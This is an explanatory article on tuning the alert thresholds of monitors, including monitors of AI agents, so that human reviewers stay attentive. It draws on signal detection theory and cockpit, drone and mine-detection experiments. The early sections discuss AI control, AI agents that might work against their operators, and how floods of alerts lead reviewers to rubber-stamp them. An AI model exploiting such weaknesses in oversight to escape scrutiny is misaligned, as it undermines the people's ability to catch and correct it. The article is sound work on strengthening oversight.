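# Should AI monitors be tuned to keep their human overseers skeptical?

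## How a monitor's threshold affects the person reviewing its alerts

A monitor is an automated system that checks for a problem and alerts a person, the reviewer, when it finds signs of one. The reviewer looks at each alert and decides whether to act. Aircraft have monitors for dangerous terrain, hospitals attach them to patients, airports use them to search X-ray images of luggage, and some companies use AI systems to monitor their AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. A typical monitor scores each case and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that somebody has to choose.

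Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more problems but produces more false alarms. The effect on the person reviewing its alerts is harder to predict. People who work with a very good monitor may stop checking it, and then nobody catches its few errors. One possible remedy is to set the threshold to accept more errors of one kind than would be best for the monitor alone, so that the reviewer stays skeptical.

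The idea is of interest now because of AI oversight. *Cognitive Science*, the part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda that covers human supervision, discusses AI control, which means containing an AI system that may be working against its operators by monitoring it and limiting what it can do. The institute (AISI) is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Automated filters make the first pass, but AISI expects a human to confirm any costly step that follows. That human may face a stream of data that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive to the rare failure, and AISI asks researchers for ways to mitigate the problem. Adjusting the threshold is among the easiest changes an operator could try, since it involves one number and no new model.

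### Hits, misses and alert precision

In signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, an alert is a hit if the case is a real problem and a false alarm if it is harmless. When the monitor raises no alert, the outcome is a miss if the case is a real problem and a correct rejection if it is harmless. The hit rate H is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that do.

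Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe the evidence in each case as a point on a line. Harmless cases scatter around one average and real problems around a higher one, and the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, marks how much evidence it takes before the decision-maker says "problem". If both curves have the same spread, H and F determine both quantities:

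d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is about 1.96. A higher c means a stricter criterion. The same two numbers describe both people and machines. A monitor's criterion is its threshold, which a designer sets. A reviewer also has a criterion, but nobody sets it directly. Much of the argument about tuning for skepticism is about how changing the monitor's threshold affects the reviewer's criterion.

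Reviewers never see H or F. They see alerts, and what matters to them is how many of those alerts are real. That share, the alert precision (statisticians call it the positive predictive value), depends also on the base rate p, the share of all cases that are real problems. Out of N cases, pN are problems, and a fraction H of those trigger an alert. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and a fraction F of those trigger one as well. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives

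alert precision = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, so p is 0.1%. One monitor, with a d′ of about 2.8, scores every action, and its operator can choose between two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 60% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harmful actions that trigger an alert | 60 | 88 |
| Harmful actions that pass in silence | 40 | 12 |
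| Alerts in all | about 560 | about 5,080 |
| Alert precision | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| Harmful actions among the unflagged ones | 1 in about 2,500 | 1 in about 7,900 |

The monitor separates harmful from harmless actions about equally well at both thresholds (d′ is 2.83 and 2.82), and only c changes, from 1.16 to 0.23. The lenient threshold flags 28 more harmful actions but adds about 4,500 false alarms, or about 160 for each extra harmful action flagged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that audit other work, evaluates a threshold by weighting misses and false alarms by how bad each one is and adding them up. By that measure, the lenient threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true of an agent that could leak a company's data. But this calculation counts every true alert as a success, and an alert stops a harmful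 action only if the reviewer recognises the action as harmful. At the lenient threshold, the reviewer gets about 57 false alarms for each true alert.

Most of this imbalance comes from the base rate. If half of the actions were harmful, the lenient threshold would give a precision of about 95%. Laboratory experiments on alerts often use this mix. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), for example, simulated a factory inspection in which half of the products were faulty, and the alerts from its two decision aids were right 70% and 90% of the time. Its participants had far more reason to believe an alert than someone watching for one harmful action in a thousand.

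The base rate also complicates the usual labels. A monitor is false-alarm-prone if most of its errors are false alarms, and miss-prone if most are misses. By these definitions, both columns of the table describe a false-alarm-prone monitor. It would become miss-prone only at a threshold so strict that the monitor missed about two thirds of the harmful actions.

### Two versions of the proposal

A reviewer can doubt a monitor's alerts or doubt its silence, and the proposal comes in a version for each.

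An operator who wants reviewers to doubt alerts sets the threshold low. Reviewers who find that most alerts are false learn not to treat an alert as proof of harm, so they open the record and judge for themselves. They also get more practice, because at the low threshold a team sees 88 harmful actions instead of 60, along with thousands of harmless ones to compare them with. Using the skill every day should help them keep it. But many false alerts can also cause the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to true alerts more slowly or not at all. The proposal is meant to make reviewers look more closely, and if doubt instead leads them to dismiss alerts quickly, it is worse than no doubt at all. A manager looking at response rates may have trouble telling which is happening.

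This version has the practical advantage that many organisations have in effect tried it, though for other reasons. Wiczorek and Meyer point out in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* that designers usually follow a fail-safe rule and minimise misses, so most decision aids are already prone to false alarms.

To make the reviewer doubt that unflagged actions are safe, the operator sets the threshold high. A reviewer who knows that the monitor misses things will also check cases it did not flag. In the example, the strict threshold passes 40 harmful actions, which is a good reason to sample the unflagged ones. Few reviewers would discover this on their own, though, because checking an alert is enough to expose a false alarm, while a miss is found only if someone examines the unflagged case or damage turns up later. Someone who spot-checked 500 unflagged actions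 at the strict threshold would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a harmful one, and would probably be reassured. Reviewers therefore need another reason to doubt the monitor, such as a regular report of what it missed.

The word "skeptical" can mislead because it can describe opposite tendencies. *Beyond Accuracy* uses "over-skeptical" for an overseer that rejects valid work because it reports problems too readily. A reviewer who has learned to doubt alerts reports problems less readily.

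Economists have worked out a related idea, with AI quality in place of the threshold. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an employer who relies on an AI and a human employee to find out which project is worth pursuing. The AI learns the answer with probability E. The employee learns it with probability e, which rises with effort, and effort is a cost that the employee bears. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI has learned nothing, so a better AI leaves less reason to work. In the simplest form of the model the employee settles on e = 1 − E, and the employer receives, as a share of the best possible payoff,

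E + α(1 − E)²

where α measures how well the employee's favourite project suits the employer. Take α = 1, so that the two want the same thing. A perfect AI yields 1. An AI that never learns anything also yields 1, because the employee then does all the work. An AI that learns the answer half of the time yields 0.75, and in this special case every AI between useless and perfect leaves the employer worse off than having none. The result depends on strong assumptions, above all that the employee can reach certainty by trying hard enough and that the employer does not pay for the trying. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an account of the model for general readers, describes the sweet spot as an AI that errs often enough to "keep human coworkers on their toes". Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, took a similar model to 181 professional recruiters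 and found that those who received lower-quality AI advice judged job applicants more accurately.

Lowering a monitor's quality, however, is different from moving its threshold. A worse monitor has a lower d′, and its owner gets nothing in exchange except, perhaps, a more attentive reviewer. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and trades one kind of error for another, so the owner gains 28 hits or avoids 4,500 false alarms even if the reviewer behaves as before. That makes the threshold much safer to experiment with. The difference also limits how far the economists' result applies to thresholds. In their basic model, the AI fails by coming up with nothing, which resembles a miss, and there are no false alarms that take the employee time to clear up. Athey and colleagues come closer to modeling false alarms in an extension where the employee has the final say and the AI sometimes recommends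 a project the employee particularly dislikes. In that case, the employee works harder to avoid depending on the AI's choice.

### Compliance and reliance

Research on warnings has standard terms for the two kinds of trust at issue. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alert as if it were true, from reliance, which is treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. The paper's example is a simplified cockpit with a warning of ice in the carburetor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who acts against the ice when the warning appears is complying, while one who takes no precautions unless it appears is relying. Experimental results in an earlier paper, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that such a distinction might exist.

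A reviewer who went purely by the statistics would base compliance on the alert precision and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are harmless (the negative predictive value). In the example, moving from the strict to the lenient threshold cuts the precision from 10.7% to 1.7%, so compliance should fall. But harmful actions also drop from one in 2,500 unflagged cases to one in 7,900, so reliance should rise. Moving to the strict threshold does the reverse. This complicates the false-alarm version of the proposal, because either change makes the reviewer more doubtful of one kind of output and more trusting of the other.

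Real reviewers may not separate their trust in alerts (compliance) from their trust in the absence of alerts (reliance). Wiczorek and Meyer note in *Asymmetric effects* that in several experiments false alarms reduced both, whereas misses reduced only reliance. If that pattern held outside the laboratory, the false-alarm version would have a benefit that the arithmetic leaves out, because annoyed reviewers would also keep checking the unflagged cases.

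In a 2019 experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance by estimating each participant's criterion c when working alone, on items the aid had marked red (an alert), and on items it had marked green (no alert). Compliance is how far c drops from its unaided value after a red cue, and reliance is how far it rises after a green one. Someone with a c of 0.3 alone, −0.5 after red and 0.9 after green would have a compliance of 0.8 and a reliance of 0.6.

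Both are shifts in the reviewer's criterion, and neither measures how well the reviewer tells true alerts from false ones. A lower threshold could therefore reduce a reviewer's compliance without changing their sensitivity (d′), in which case they would dismiss more alerts of every sort, including real ones. The proposal helps only if the reviewer's sensitivity improves, through closer inspection or practice, or if their criterion was in the wrong place to start with and the shift corrects it.

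### Automation bias, complacency and the decline of attention

The record seldom shows why a reviewer let a real problem through, and the possible explanations call for different remedies. Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the monitor was silent (an error of omission). Complacency means checking a trusted system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, describes complacency as occurring when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping because attention is central to both.

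The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and simple practice did not overcome complacency. These findings support adjusting the monitor, because they suggest that telling reviewers to be careful will not be enough. They are also some evidence against the idea that frequent false alarms help by keeping reviewers in practice, though practice at recognising harmful actions might still improve their judgement when they do look.

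Attention can also fade with no automation present. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watching for rare signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a 60-year dispute over whether the watchers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. A loss of sensitivity should produce fewer hits and more false alarms, while a stricter criterion should reduce both. But in many of these tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so the number can hardly fall, and, as Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, a stricter criterion then becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate find the stricter criterion in most of the literature. They regard some of the reported losses of sensitivity as artifacts,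 either of this floor or of periods when people had stopped watching altogether, but they think dismissing them all is unwarranted.

One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then cut back until they report about as many as actually occur. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. A reviewer who did the same with the lenient monitor's alerts would gradually come to confirm about 1.7% of them. That matches the share of alerts that are real, but the reviewer could still confirm the wrong ones.

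Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or even removed the decline. False alarms could conceivably have some of the same effect, since each one interrupts the watch and gives feedback to a reviewer who checks it. But a telephone call also interrupts the watch, without requiring 5,000 alerts.

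### What else changes with the threshold

When an operator lowers the threshold, at least four things change for the reviewer at once: trust in the monitor, workload, the share of real problems in the queue, and the difficulty of the items in it. If reviewers did better after the change, that alone wouldn't show that skepticism was the reason.

The threshold's effect on workload is the easiest to quantify. If each alert takes two minutes to review, the strict threshold in the example creates about 19 hours of work and the lenient one about 170. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and describes how repeated requests for approval erode scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. Lowering the threshold to keep reviewers thinking could therefore produce so many alerts that they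 rubber-stamp them instead.

The share of alerts that are real problems affects a reviewer's judgments, whatever the reviewer thinks of the monitor. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which targets appeared in 2% to 36% of trials. As targets became rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, as they would if they required stronger evidence before reporting one. The experiment involved no automated aid, so distrust of a machine cannot have caused the change.

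The threshold's effect on how hard the alerts are to judge is less obvious. The roughly 4,500 extra alerts at the lenient threshold have middling scores, and they include 28 harmful actions that the monitor scored as relatively innocent. The strict threshold produces fewer alerts, but its false alarms are the harmless actions that most resembled harmful ones. How hard either set is to review depends on whether the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the monitor. A reviewer who can consult information the monitor lacked, such as the agent's instructions or a colleague who asked for the work, may settle a case that scored right at the threshold in seconds.

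Research on AI oversight offers limited help in separating these effects. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of it is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, with little about how oversight works on the job. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, baggage screeners, air traffic controllers and nurses, who have worked with imperfect monitors for decades.

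## Cockpit simulations that compared false alarms with misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) tested 32 University of Illinois students in a flight simulator. It compared two monitors of equal quality, one prone to missing problems and the other to raising false alarms. The report favours the monitor that misses problems, but its figures also suggest that the students would have done no worse without either monitor.

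### One gauge and two faulty monitors

Each student had two tasks of equal priority. One was to use a joystick to keep a ball from drifting to the edge of a box on the screen. The other was to watch a gauge with a constantly moving needle. A target value and a permitted deviation, such as 5,500 and 800, appeared above the gauge. A reading outside that range was a system failure, and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read and changed the target and range every 30 seconds, so checking it took some mental arithmetic.

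After a practice round, every student went through 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. Eight students worked without a monitor. The others, in three groups of eight, had a monitor that announced failures in a synthetic voice. One group's monitor was always right. The false-alarm-prone monitor announced all 40 failures but also raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss-prone monitor never raised a false alarm, but it announced only 8 of the 40 failures.

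Both faulty monitors were right in 60% of the trials. Counting a perfect score as half an error, as the report does for its participants, gives both a d′ of 1.4, with a criterion of −1.54 for the false-alarm-prone monitor and +1.54 for the miss-prone one. The miss-prone monitor's 8 alerts were all true, and the false-alarm-prone monitor's 8 silences were all safe. Each monitor's other 72 outputs were of little use. Only 56% of the false-alarm-prone monitor's alerts were real failures, and 44% of the miss-prone monitor's silences hid one. In principle, users of either monitor could skip a check in 8 of the 80 trials. Users of the false-alarm-prone monitor could also leave the gauge alone until they heard the voice alert.

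| | No monitor | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| True alerts the students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms the students accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
| Monitor's misses that the students missed too | – | – | – | 5% |
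| Failures wrongly reported when the monitor was rightly silent | – | 7% | 8% | 18% |

Students with the miss-prone monitor had a higher d′ than those with the false-alarm-prone one, and they responded in less than half the time. With the rows of the table combined, the two groups caught similar shares of all failures, about 96% with the miss-prone monitor and 93% with the false-alarm-prone one. The difference in d′ came more from the harmless trials, where students with the miss-prone monitor wrongly reported a failure 18% of the time and those with the false-alarm-prone monitor did so about 30% of the time, mostly because they accepted a false alarm.

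That result is odd if one expects false alarms to make people dismiss alerts. These students knew that their monitor raised false alarms, and they took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect monitor. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking the gauge. Yet they still accepted a third of the false alarms, and the report found no significant difference in criterion between the groups. The false-alarm version of the proposal depends on doubt improving inspection. In this experiment, doubt made the students slower, and their d′ was a full point lower than for students with no monitor.

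The miss-prone version did better. Students using it read the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures it missed. When it gave a spoken alert, they responded as fast as users of the perfect monitor. Knowing about the misses had made them check unflagged cases without making them doubt the alerts.

But the students without a monitor also read the gauge themselves, and they did at least as well. The miss-prone monitor's users did not differ significantly from them in d′ or response time. Skepticism had brought these users back to roughly the level they would have reached without a monitor.

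The faulty monitors also seem to have made the students worse at the joystick task. The average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone monitor and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The report's text lists average errors of 131 with the perfect monitor and 98 with no monitor. These two figures are probably swapped, because a lower error is better and, according to the same text, the perfect monitor tended to improve tracking. In either order, both are well below the errors with the faulty monitors, and the students with no monitor tracked significantly better than the two faulty-monitor groups combined. This is a little puzzling, because students with a faulty monitor were free to ignore it.

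The experiment made it unusually easy for students to doubt the monitor when it was likely to be wrong. Students who checked the gauge when the monitor was silent found a failure 44% of the time. In the earlier example of an AI monitor with a strict threshold, only about one in 2,500 unflagged actions was harmful. The experimenters also told the students which kind of error to expect. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's answer was correct, so anyone who overlooked a failure found out within half a minute.

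### Where the drone pilots looked

Response times and error rates are indirect evidence of skepticism. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured it more directly by recording where 39 student pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to fly to a series of targets and report what they saw there, search the ground along the way for small camouflaged objects, and watch a set of gauges for system failures. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, and if the pilot had not noticed it by then, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded.

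The four groups again had no monitor, a perfect one, a false-alarm-prone one or a miss-prone one. The pilots with faulty monitors knew which error would be more common. Each session had ten failures. The false-alarm-prone monitor raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone monitor raised one false alarm and missed three failures. Both had a reported reliability of 60%.

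| | No monitor | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged objects found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy periods | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

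The delay before the first look runs from the alert, or from the start of the failure for pilots without a monitor.

In quiet periods, pilots with the miss-prone monitor watched the gauges more than any other group, including pilots with no monitor. Their skepticism changed their behaviour but did not improve detection, since every group caught every failure in those periods. In busy periods, when pilots were inspecting a target on the ground, those with the miss-prone monitor caught 58% of the failures, against 92% for those without a monitor. The gaze figures don't cover busy periods, so they cannot show why. Perhaps the pilots checked the gauges when they had time and relied on the monitor when they were busy, even though they knew it was prone to misses. The extra looking may also have made them miss some of the camouflaged objects, though that trend was not statistically significant.

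The false-alarm-prone monitor made busy pilots slow to act on its alerts. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, almost as long as pilots who had heard no alert. Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent about 7.5 seconds longer than users of the perfect monitor checking that the failure was real. This left them little spare time within the 30 seconds available, and they detected only 42% of the failures. In quiet periods the same pilots responded within about three seconds, so their distrust mattered only when they had something more pressing to do. That is discouraging for anyone planning to send more alerts to reviewers with a full queue.

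Each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot faced only a few failures during busy periods, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The order of the groups is more informative because it agrees with the later experiment on students. In both experiments, people using the false-alarm-prone monitor were worse at detecting failures than people using the miss-prone one, and people without a monitor did better than either group.

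The monitors in these studies were poor, so the results may not settle how strict a threshold should be. According to Wickens and colleagues, a monitor stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70%, and the ones they tested were only 60% reliable. The students in the gauge experiment had a d′ of about 3 on their own, so they had little to learn from a machine with a d′ of 1.4. A monitor that detects more than its reviewer does might still be worth having when its threshold is strict. The two studies do show that making people skeptical of a poor monitor does not make it useful.

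### Why false alarms can make people doubt silence

Both experiments showed a side effect that the definitions of compliance and reliance would not predict. In the gauge experiment, the false-alarm-prone monitor never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to look at the gauge until the voice spoke. Yet they tracked worse than users of the perfect monitor, even before any alert had sounded, which Dixon and colleagues take as clear evidence of reduced reliance. The drone pilots with the false-alarm-prone monitor likewise spent 11.3% of their time looking at the gauges, about twice as much as those with the perfect monitor.

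This is the spillover that Wiczorek and Meyer noted in earlier experiments. Whether it would also occur outside a cockpit depends on why people looked.

Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. One is that a sudden voice distracts people from other work. The false-alarm-prone monitor gave a voice alert in 72 of the 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect monitor and 8 for the miss-prone one. Distraction doesn't fully explain the tracking errors, though, because the researchers measured tracking in the first seconds of each trial, before any alert. The disruption would have to carry over from one trial to the next.

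Another explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, and annoying, so a person may come to think of the monitor as generally unreliable without keeping track of how it fails. This is plausible for ordinary users but less convincing for these students, who knew that their monitor's errors would be false alarms and saw after each trial whether their own answer had been right.

The students may also have looked at the gauge early so that they would be ready to judge the alert. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because the students then took longer to decide, and preparation should have made them quicker. But the students could have looked early to prepare even if it didn't help. They had to judge an alert in nine trials out of ten, against a range that changed every time, so working out the range in advance would have been sensible. Users of the perfect monitor never needed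 to read the gauge. If this explanation is right, the early glances had little to do with distrusting the monitor's silence.

The difference matters for a reviewer of AI agents. A pilot who checks a gauge while the monitor is silent is looking at the same gauge the next alert will be about, so checking early is useful preparation. A reviewer with a queue of separate records doesn't prepare for the next alert by opening an unflagged one. In that setting, the spillover would probably disappear if preparation caused it, but might persist if the cause was a general loss of trust.

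Later work has not settled whether the spillover is general. *On the relation between reliance and compliance* describes an experiment that varied the accuracy of alerts and the accuracy of silences. Reliance depended on the accuracy of the alerts, but compliance did not depend on the accuracy of the silences, much as in the gauge experiment. Schuler's doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), reports no such spillover. In one of its experiments, 125 people combined a tracking task with a search for threats. They learned from feedback on each trial and adjusted their responses to alarms independently of their responses to silences.

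Schuler also pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that people verify a monitor's output more often when the monitor performs worse. Misses seemed to increase checking more than false alarms did, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). This gives some support to using a miss-prone monitor to get people to check, but it doesn't show how much the checking accomplishes. The two cockpit experiments provide little evidence on that question for the false-alarm-prone monitor, because it missed no failures in the gauge experiment and only one in the drone flights, which left almost nothing for the extra checks to find.

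### A milder shift towards false alarms

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe reported results that seem to point the other way. Their student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles of their own. A monitor warned them of these conflicts. In the first experiment, twelve pilots used a monitor that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in a run of 80 aircraft. In the second, twelve others used one that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The paper sometimes calls the first monitor miss-prone, but its errors were evenly balanced. The two monitors were of similar quality, with a d′ of 1.33 and 1.54 when they gave simple on-off alerts.

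The pilots whose monitor raised more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their tracking error was about 11% lower, and their d′ for telling conflicts from harmless traffic was 3.38, against 1.89 in the first experiment. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted the improvement in tracking. When a monitor misses fewer conflicts, the pilot can leave it alone for longer and keep looking at the main task. On this account, the lower threshold helped because the pilots trusted the monitor more when it was silent, not because they were skeptical of it.

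The jump in d′ is harder to explain, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests that pilots did better in the second experiment because they responded to alerts more slowly, and a conflict becomes easier to judge as two aircraft get closer. But the average response time did not differ significantly between the experiments. Responses were about a second slower only under some conditions, such as when the tracking task was easy. Each experiment also used a different group of only twelve pilots, so some of the gain may come from differences between the groups. The improvement is large for a modest change in the monitor, so the argument for low thresholds should not rely much on it until someone repeats the result.

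The evidence on compliance is also mixed. The paper's abstract reports that compliance fell as false alarms increased, which fits the slower responses under some conditions. But a separate analysis compared pilots' response times when the monitor caught a conflict with their response times when it missed one. For the on-off alerts, this analysis indicated that both compliance and reliance were higher with the monitor that raised more false alarms.

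The cry-wolf effect was weak at most, perhaps because an alert was still a good reason to look. With the balanced monitor, 36 of 46 on-off alerts were true, a precision of 78%. With the false-alarm-prone monitor, precision was 70%, according to the paper. Switching to that monitor cut missed conflicts from ten to four and made the alerts only slightly less reliable. In the gauge experiment, the precisions of the two faulty monitors were much further apart, at 56% and 100%.

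Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a threshold which favours false alarms is justified, but they advise caution about more extreme settings, particularly where problems are rare and most alerts are false. AI oversight is an extreme case of this. In the earlier example, even the strict threshold gave a precision of about 11%, and no monitor in the cockpit studies had a precision nearly that low.

In some runs of the same experiments, the monitor had three levels instead of a single threshold, with an intermediate warning for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit, so that pilots would interrupt their other tasks only for serious alerts. The extra level brought no general benefit, and tracking was slightly worse with it in the first experiment. Schuler tested a related idea by telling people how likely the monitor was to be right. They adjusted their behaviour only slightly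 faster than people who had to learn this from experience.

### Steady and changing reliability

The monitors described so far had a constant error rate. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, suspected that this constancy was itself a cause of complacency. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a first impression of something and stops questioning it as later encounters match it. A monitor with a constant error rate would keep confirming the person's first impression, whether good or mediocre, while a varying error rate might lead them to keep questioning it.

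Twenty-four adults completed a flight simulation with three tasks. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while an automatic system watched four meters and corrected malfunctions. When the system caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the malfunction disappeared within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the malfunction and press a key. All of the system's errors were misses, so the experiment tested the miss-prone version of the proposal.

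Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For a quarter of the participants, the system caught 14 malfunctions (87.5%) in every block, and for another quarter it caught 9 (56.25%). For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

People whose system alternated between good and poor performance soon caught most of the faults it missed, and their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block. People with a steady system caught a far smaller share, with no significant difference between steadily good and steadily poor systems. Those with the poor system had seven faults to find every ten minutes, compared with two for those with the good one, but this did not make them more watchful. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. The alternating group showed no measurable loss in tracking or fuel management, so its advantage did not come simply from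 neglecting other work.

This is a serious problem for the idea of making a monitor miss more to keep people alert. If people catch the same share of the misses with either system, three and a half times as many faults get past both system and person when the system is steadily poor as when it is steadily good. Someone who caught half of the good system's misses would have to catch 86% of the poor system's to let through no more faults. With only six people in each steady group, a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but probably not one that large.

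This result seems to conflict with the gauge experiment, where students caught 95% of the failures that a miss-prone monitor had missed. The instructions may account for much of the difference. The students treated both of their tasks as equally important, knew that their monitor would miss failures and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The participants in the flight simulation knew only that the system was not completely reliable, and the experimenters had told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel. When they overlooked a fault, it corrected itself after ten seconds and they weren't told they had missed it. Reviewers of unflagged AI actions are closer to the situation in the flight simulation, unless somebody audits the monitor and tells them what it missed.

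Varying the reliability worked even without such feedback, and an operator could imitate it by moving the threshold back and forth, but the monitor would then spend part of its time at a worse setting. The alternating system left an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block to the participant. If participants caught 80% of these, about 0.9 went unnoticed. The steadily good system left two, so more went unnoticed with it than with the alternating system if its users caught fewer than 55% of them. The report describes detection in the steady groups as low and finds that people and system together did better with alternating reliability. But that comparison combines the steadily good and steadily poor systems, so it does not establish that an operator with a good system should make it worse in alternate ten-minute periods. The simulated system also never raised a false alarm, whereas a real monitor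 would raise more of them whenever its threshold was low.

The experimenters then switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, leaving participants to handle every malfunction themselves. The people who had used the steady system became more watchful, but still less so than the alternating group, although both groups had done about equally well when practising the task by hand. So even a total breakdown, which is about the strongest reason to be skeptical of a system, did not fully undo the effect of 100 minutes of steady operation.

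Later experiments support the main finding. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1997 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that compared a steady reliability of 87.5% with alternating reliability. People again did poorly with the steady system, even when the meters were in the centre of the screen, so placing the meters off to one side was not the only cause. The 1997 study left out the steadily poor system, so the finding that counts most against the miss-prone version has been tested less than the benefit of alternation.

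Another remedy, giving people no task except watching the system, worked without any change to the monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. When watching the system was their only task, participants detected its failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference. Malfunctions were frequent in these simulations, however, and a person with nothing else to do might still lose concentration if malfunctions were rare. In a 1989 experiment described by Prinzel, Thackray and Touchstone asked people to direct simulated air traffic for two hours with an automated aid that failed only twice. Participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second.

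## Baggage screening and target search: aids with different thresholds, and planted test images

In the cockpit experiments, people had to turn away from another task to check an alert. People who search images for mines or weapons look at every image anyway, and the monitor (usually called a decision aid in this research) marks the ones that look suspicious. A false alarm interrupts them less, so the threshold's effect on their judgment is easier to see.

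### Mine detection at two thresholds

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 people at Dalhousie University to look for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine. Each participant worked through two blocks of 100 images with a simulated monitor, which drew a box around any object it classified as a mine. The researchers changed only the monitor's threshold between blocks, keeping its d′ at 2.00 and its reliability at 83%.

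| | Stricter threshold | More lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Misses, in 50 images with a mine | 11 (22%) | 5 (10%) |
| Alert precision | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that contained a mine | 20% | 12% |
| Participants' accuracy | 81% | 82% |
| Criterion c of participants not told the false-alarm rate | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Criterion c of participants told the rate | 1.12 | 1.09 |

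Before each of these blocks, the experimenters told one group how often to expect a false alarm and left the other group to find out. The uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the monitor raised more alerts, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The informed participants kept almost the same criterion throughout. Telling people the false-alarm rate made them less likely to copy the monitor's bias, but it did not significantly improve their d′.

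Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed group's shift undesirable, because mines were equally common in both blocks. But it may have helped a little, since a reviewer who is too strict benefits from copying a lenient monitor. A criterion of about 1.1 and an accuracy of 82% imply that participants missed more than a third of the mines and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Because half of the images contained mines, they would have made fewer errors by reporting more. At the same d′, moving c from 1.12 to 1.01 finds about four more mines in every hundred and adds one false alarm in roughly 500 harmless images.

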